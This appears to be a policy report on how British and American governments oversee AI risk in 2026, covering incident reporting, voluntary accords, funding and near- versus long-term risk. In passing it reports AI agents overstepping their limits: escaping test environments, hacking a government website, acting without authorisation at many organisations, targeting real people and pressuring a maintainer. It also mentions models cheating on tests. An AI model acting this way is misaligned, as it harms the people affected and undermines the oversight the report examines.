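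A 24-hour deadline gets help to the victim quickly and can warn similar organisations, but a report made that early is less likely to show what AI contributed. A week after the attack on the department began, for example, investigators had still not publicly confirmed that AI was involved. The committee's proposal is wider than the bill's main rule because it would also cover near misses and incidents at the developers. The clause on AI agents might cover some of these, depending on the regulations that follow.

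The United States has relied on companies to report incidents themselves. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures are useful, but officials can't tell from them how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many other companies had similar ones and didn't report them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The two-page document asks for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained:

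- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways. The last of these is a form of loss of control that Executive Order 14409 left out. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, although the text allows the measures to become law later.

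The White House later said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The director oversees the American intelligence agencies, which know far more than CAISI about who might want to misuse a model. But putting an intelligence chief in charge may also make the public less likely to see the evidence.

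Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

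Congress and the press can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to check whether the audit is any good. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors will start work without an agreed standard. Early auditors could help write better standards, but each company will be paying its own auditor.

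The bigger weakness is that the published terms do not require anyone to tell the government or the public about a bad result. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

### Burnham's committee and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the day the British government published AISI's letter about AI development outpacing human control, Burnham responded by announcing an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A committee of senior ministers can settle disputes that neither AISI nor a single department can, such as whether to risk losing access to a model by demanding a test. Burnham did not give the committee any new power over developers.

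The Budget added £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this will go to testing.

Burnham also proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, to be signed when Britain hosts the G20. He suggested four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage risks; and AI serves the public good. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the ten gaps, asked whether companies would accept this after Anthropic had redacted an evaluator's report. Burnham replied that some people in the industry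 had told him intervention was needed, but he did not name a company that had agreed to the principles.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Manchester summit follows on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI's directors thought AI development could speed up substantially during 2027, so an agreement signed that November might come too late to govern the change. The MPs had asked ministers to publish their negotiating priorities and milestones within three months, and warned them not to delay safeguards at home while they pursued a treaty.

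Getting American support is the main obstacle. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). G20 agreements depend on consensus, so Britain may have to choose between a vague text that the US will sign and a firmer one without the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

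### Voluntary promises or a regulator

Governments have learned much of what they know about frontier models through voluntary arrangements, and companies might share less with a tester that could ban their products. Laws are also slower to change than voluntary terms, and a law that named Zero Energy as the test for dangerous hacking would have been out of date within months. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, has warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow releases and hold back innovation.

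The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* addresses the first problem by arguing that AISI should be an independent technical body without regulatory powers. The MPs' plan also separates the tester from the regulator. This separation would only partly reassure developers, because the regulator would use AISI's findings, but companies would at least know that the people attacking their safeguards could not ban the model themselves.

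Voluntary promises are weakest when safety is expensive. A developer that finds a serious flaw a week before a launch must weigh the danger to others against lost sales, knowing that a competitor may not wait. A legal duty on both companies would reduce that pressure. OpenAI has itself called for compulsory safety requirements and independent assessment for the largest developers, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article points out that expensive rules can protect rich companies from smaller competitors. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce that problem.

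In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for legislation covering discrimination, privacy and redress as well as frontier dangers. The committee found that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release they consider too dangerous. It wanted a single AI regulator, with lighter duties for low-risk systems. This regulator would cover harms now outside AISI's remit, but its work would be much broader than what the business committee proposed two months later.

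The evidence favours limited legislation that requires companies to give testers access and report incidents, and that lets the government stop a release under published criteria, with a right of appeal. The companies' cooperation has been valuable, but the loss of early access in September showed that it can end without notice. The June shutdown showed that a government without a clear statutory process may still intervene, in a way that nobody outside can evaluate.

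A law would also need enough testers to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and each evaluation takes one team three weeks. A single team would need 60 weeks to evaluate one year's models, so it would miss some deadlines, and developers could release those models before the evaluations were finished.

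## Why near-term and long-term risks are hard to cover together

Hiring more testers would help CAISI keep up with new models, but those testers couldn't tell the Department of Labor how many call-centre jobs AI had replaced. Still, the breadth of AI risk alone can't explain why neither government assesses near-term and long-term risks together. Britain's National Risk Register is a single programme, and it brings together 87 risks even though no one office understands them all.

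### Payroll records and expert guesses

Near-term harms often leave records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure the fall in young people's employment because ADP keeps payroll data on them, and they can repeat the measurement every month. Nobody has a record of AI systems permanently escaping human control, so estimates of that danger depend on models and judgement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

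Experts also disagree about what the danger is. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts were asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe as impossible. Another thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically.

Waiting does not settle such disagreements quickly. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, another puts it at 2 per cent, and a minister thinks each equally likely to be right. After five years without a catastrophe, the minister should still give the second adviser a 48 per cent chance of being right, down from 50, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 20. If the advisers disagreed by that much about job losses, five years of payroll data would easily settle the matter.

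Officials sometimes have better evidence about future risks than about current ones. They have poor data on discrimination by hiring software, which is already happening, but better data on how often models cheat in tests, which is relevant to a danger that may be years away.

### Jobs, deaths and control

Even good estimates are hard to compare when they use different units. Officials can convert some of them into money. British departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million when they appraise road schemes. If losing a job costs a worker £20,000 before they find another, 100 lost jobs would count the same as one death. Many people would reject that comparison, but they could argue about the figures. Loss of control is harder to value in money, because a system that people can no longer switch off may not have harmed anyone yet, and the value of keeping control of it depends on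 what it would do later.

The register avoids some of this difficulty by scoring seven kinds of harm separately before combining them. Officials could add loss of control as an eighth, but they would first have to decide what separates a score of 2 from a score of 3.

People also use the word "risk" differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four meanings: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Suppose AISI lists weak safeguards as a risk and the Bank of England lists a cyberattack on banks. Weak safeguards are a cause and the cyberattack is an event they could help bring about, so a minister who added the two together would count some of the danger twice.

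### Specialists, remits and emergencies

Few people have the knowledge of both biology and AI needed to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK called AI biosecurity "a very specific field" and welcomed the government's plan for a specialised laboratory. The laboratory will probably recruit from the same small group as AISI's biology team, so it could slow AISI's tests at first.

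This shortage explains less of the gap between near-term and long-term work, because the two compete for money and software engineers but rarely for the same specialists. An economist who studies entry-level jobs, for example, would not otherwise be testing a model's advice on virology.

Narrow remits are a more serious obstacle. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). If those organisations reported to ten different regulators, each regulator would hear of about ten incidents and might treat them as ordinary break-ins. Only OpenAI would know that the incidents had a common source. Kasirzadeh describes a similar "risk fragmentation problem" in frameworks for classifying AI risks. Because separate frameworks cover social harms and catastrophes, dangers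 that fall between them can build up unnoticed.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that in October 2026 British ministers assigned the culture department, the NCSC and AISI to work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. Those bodies are well suited to handling a security breach but less well placed to notice an agent making bad decisions about job applications or benefit claims, because other bodies oversee those decisions.

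Emergencies take people away from slower work. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The problem temporarily took 32 British government services offline, and NCSC experts worked with OpenAI to contain it, as Paul reported in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*. AISI had interrupted its research that summer, stopping a group of evaluations after its agents targeted real people.

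Suppose ten researchers start a two-year study of how people come to depend on chatbots. Six times a year, an emergency takes five of them away for four weeks. The team loses 120 of its roughly 460 working weeks a year, so the study takes about two years and eight months. By then, many people would have stopped using the models it studied.

The Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit would protect researchers' time, but only if it hired new people instead of borrowing AISI's staff.

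### How autonomous hacking changed category

In October 2023, autonomous hacking was a long-term risk because it required systems more capable than any that existed, but it became a near-term risk in less than three years.

| Date | Evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | British government scientists think generative AI is unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 | Long-term |
| January 2024 | The NCSC expects that finding software flaws will still need human experts in the near term | Long-term |
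| April 2025 | A model solves one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks for the first time | Long-term, but closer |
| May 2025 | The NCSC thinks fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 | Long-term, but closer |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes a simulated attack on a company network | Near-term, for those with access |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent hacks an Australian government website | Near-term |
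| November 2026 | The NCSC reports a rise in attacks using autonomous tools | Near-term |

The 2023 forecast was correct, as far as public evidence shows, but it was little help to anyone planning for 2026. Only part of the risk has moved from long-term to near-term, because that autumn's attacks were crude. An AI agent that could reliably get past a capable security team would still be a long-term risk. If a government had separate offices for near-term and long-term risks, both would now have to work on hacking.

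Reviews can't easily keep up with changes this fast. Ministers may not replace the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 until 2029. If a risk changes category at a random point in a four-year cycle, the next review will be two years away on average. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold in those two years.

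Budgets can go out of date as well. On 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) published plans to give AISI £66 million that financial year and £60 million in each of the next four "to maintain current operations". Less than a year later, ministers decided that AISI needed another £120 million.

### The October 2026 spending package

The extra money for AISI was part of a package that the chancellor, John Healey, announced on 24 October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the package also included £10 million a year for work on how AI will affect jobs and £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million was for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

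The Treasury gave a time period only for the jobs money, so comparing the three sums means assuming how long the other two will last.

| If the AISI and biosecurity money lasts | AISI, per year | Biosecurity, per year | Jobs, per year | Jobs as a share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120m | £165m | £10m | 3% |
| Three years | £40m | £55m | £10m | 10% |
| Four years | £30m | £41m | £10m | 12% |

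Three years is a reasonable assumption because DSIT's plan for AISI covers the next three financial years. On that basis, AISI's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. The AI Economics Institute's extra £23 million, which HM Treasury spread over three years, may be part of the £10 million a year, so adding it to the total could count some of the money twice.

Security gets most of the new money whichever period is right, but the figures don't show how ministers divided it between near-term and long-term risks. AISI works on both hacking and loss of control, and ministers have not published how it will divide its £120 million. Better disease surveillance would help against both a natural pandemic next year and a pathogen designed with AI ten years from now. Much of the biosecurity money isn't for assessing AI risk, since the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats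 from any source.

Less funding doesn't necessarily mean lower priority. Laboratory work needs equipment and secure buildings, while economic research mostly needs salaries and access to records. At £100,000 per person including overheads, £10 million a year would pay for 100 researchers. That might be plenty if companies shared their data, but far too little if the researchers had to collect it themselves.

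OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Including the credits would more than double the figure for biosecurity, but the companies may value them at the prices they charge customers, which could be well above their own costs. The laboratory would also depend heavily on two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

The Treasury's announcement included no separate sum for measuring discrimination or emotional reliance on chatbots. But much of the security money is for cyberattacks, which are also a present harm, so the omission is weak evidence that fear of catastrophe has drawn money away from work on present harms.

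### The argument over present and future harm

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi cite them for the view that talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) distracts from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. *Nature*'s editors wrote the same year that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

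*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the House of Lords' more moderate position. The Lords thought fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated, and warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But a Lords committee would not rule out catastrophe, partly because there were no early-warning indicators for it.

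Others think the gravest risks deserve priority. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, has distinguished his concerns from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias, because he did not think hers were "existentially serious". Breese reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

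The philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 70 million people in Britain means an expected loss of 70,000 lives.

If the probability is one in a million, however, the expected loss falls to 70 lives, and nobody can measure which probability is more accurate. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate a possible catastrophe, since research costs little compared with the potential loss. It is less useful for dividing a budget, because the answer depends almost entirely on the probability, which experts can't agree on.

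Kasirzadeh argues that the division between social and existential risks is misleading. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. In her main scenario, manipulation, surveillance and job losses have already damaged trust in institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

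She considers the objection that nobody could track or predict such a chain of events, and replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact. This is a good argument for better monitoring, but it does not show that accumulation is likely. If a scenario has six steps, each with an even chance given the ones before it, its probability is 1 in 64. Other chains of events could also end in collapse, so the total probability of collapse is higher than that of any one scenario, but nobody knows by how much.

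There is more reason to cover near-term and long-term risks together when present and future harms have the same cause. If developers could train models to stay within their instructions, they would reduce the danger to people like the software maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured in July 2026, and might also make more capable systems easier to control.

The 2025 changes to the two institutes' remits reflect competition mainly between security risks and other harms to society, more than between near-term and long-term risks. CAISI's remit no longer includes loss of control, a long-term risk, or discrimination, a near-term one.

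### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and everyone else was American. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Across the experiments, the researchers asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

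Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Together, the results are good evidence against a large effect on public concern, but they don't rule out a small one.

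The experiments can't show how a government would divide a budget, because a participant can give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, while a minister can't spend the same money on both. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing the same warning for years from advisers and companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't settle how such stories affect institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

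A better test would be to track how governments allocate staff and money. AISI could publish how many people worked on bias before its remit changed in February 2025 and what they did afterwards.

Public opinion might push ministers to focus on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They concluded that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public action.

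### Shared evidence, triggers and a coordinator

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a single account of the evidence on both near-term and long-term risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group of about 100 experts who produce it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, job losses, hacking and loss of control, and explained where experts disagreed. It does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for people with different political views to use the same evidence.

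The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research, so it can't fill a gap where nobody has measured anything. It also doesn't put the risks on a common scale that would help a minister divide a budget between them. AI was changing too fast for an annual report, so it added two interim updates in late 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The United States did not back that edition, which makes it less useful as common ground between Washington and London.

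Governments could respond faster if they agreed in advance on triggers, meaning events that would require officials to reassess a risk by a set date. For hacking, the trigger could be any model completing a simulated attack on a company network without help. Mythos Preview would have met this trigger in April 2026, about two months before an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian website. For jobs, it could be two consecutive quarters in which young people's employment in exposed occupations fell sharply compared with other workers'.

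Some triggers would go off by mistake. If a government had ten independent triggers, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, it would have at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of years. The first response should therefore be modest, such as a short review, instead of a ban. Kasirzadeh also wants thresholds for harms that accumulate, but those would be much harder to set, because nobody knows how much unemployment or distrust would make a society fragile.

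Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor each sector and share what they find, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Britain already has most of these bodies, including AISI for models, the AI Economics Institute for jobs, and regulators for individual sectors. Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could coordinate them. In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce coordinates work on national security, but it does not include the statisticians who measure AI's effect on jobs.

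This arrangement is more promising than a single large institute, because specialists could stay close to their data while someone else compared their results. Together they could cover AI risk, which is too broad for one team. The committee would need analysts as well as ministers. The analysts could ask each body for the same information about every risk: a range for its likelihood, a range for the harm, the date of the latest evidence and the name of the official responsible. A blank entry would show ministers that nobody was assessing that risk. The committee would also need a budget to fill such gaps. Otherwise, it could only ask bodies like AISI to do work for which they lack both the staff and the remit.
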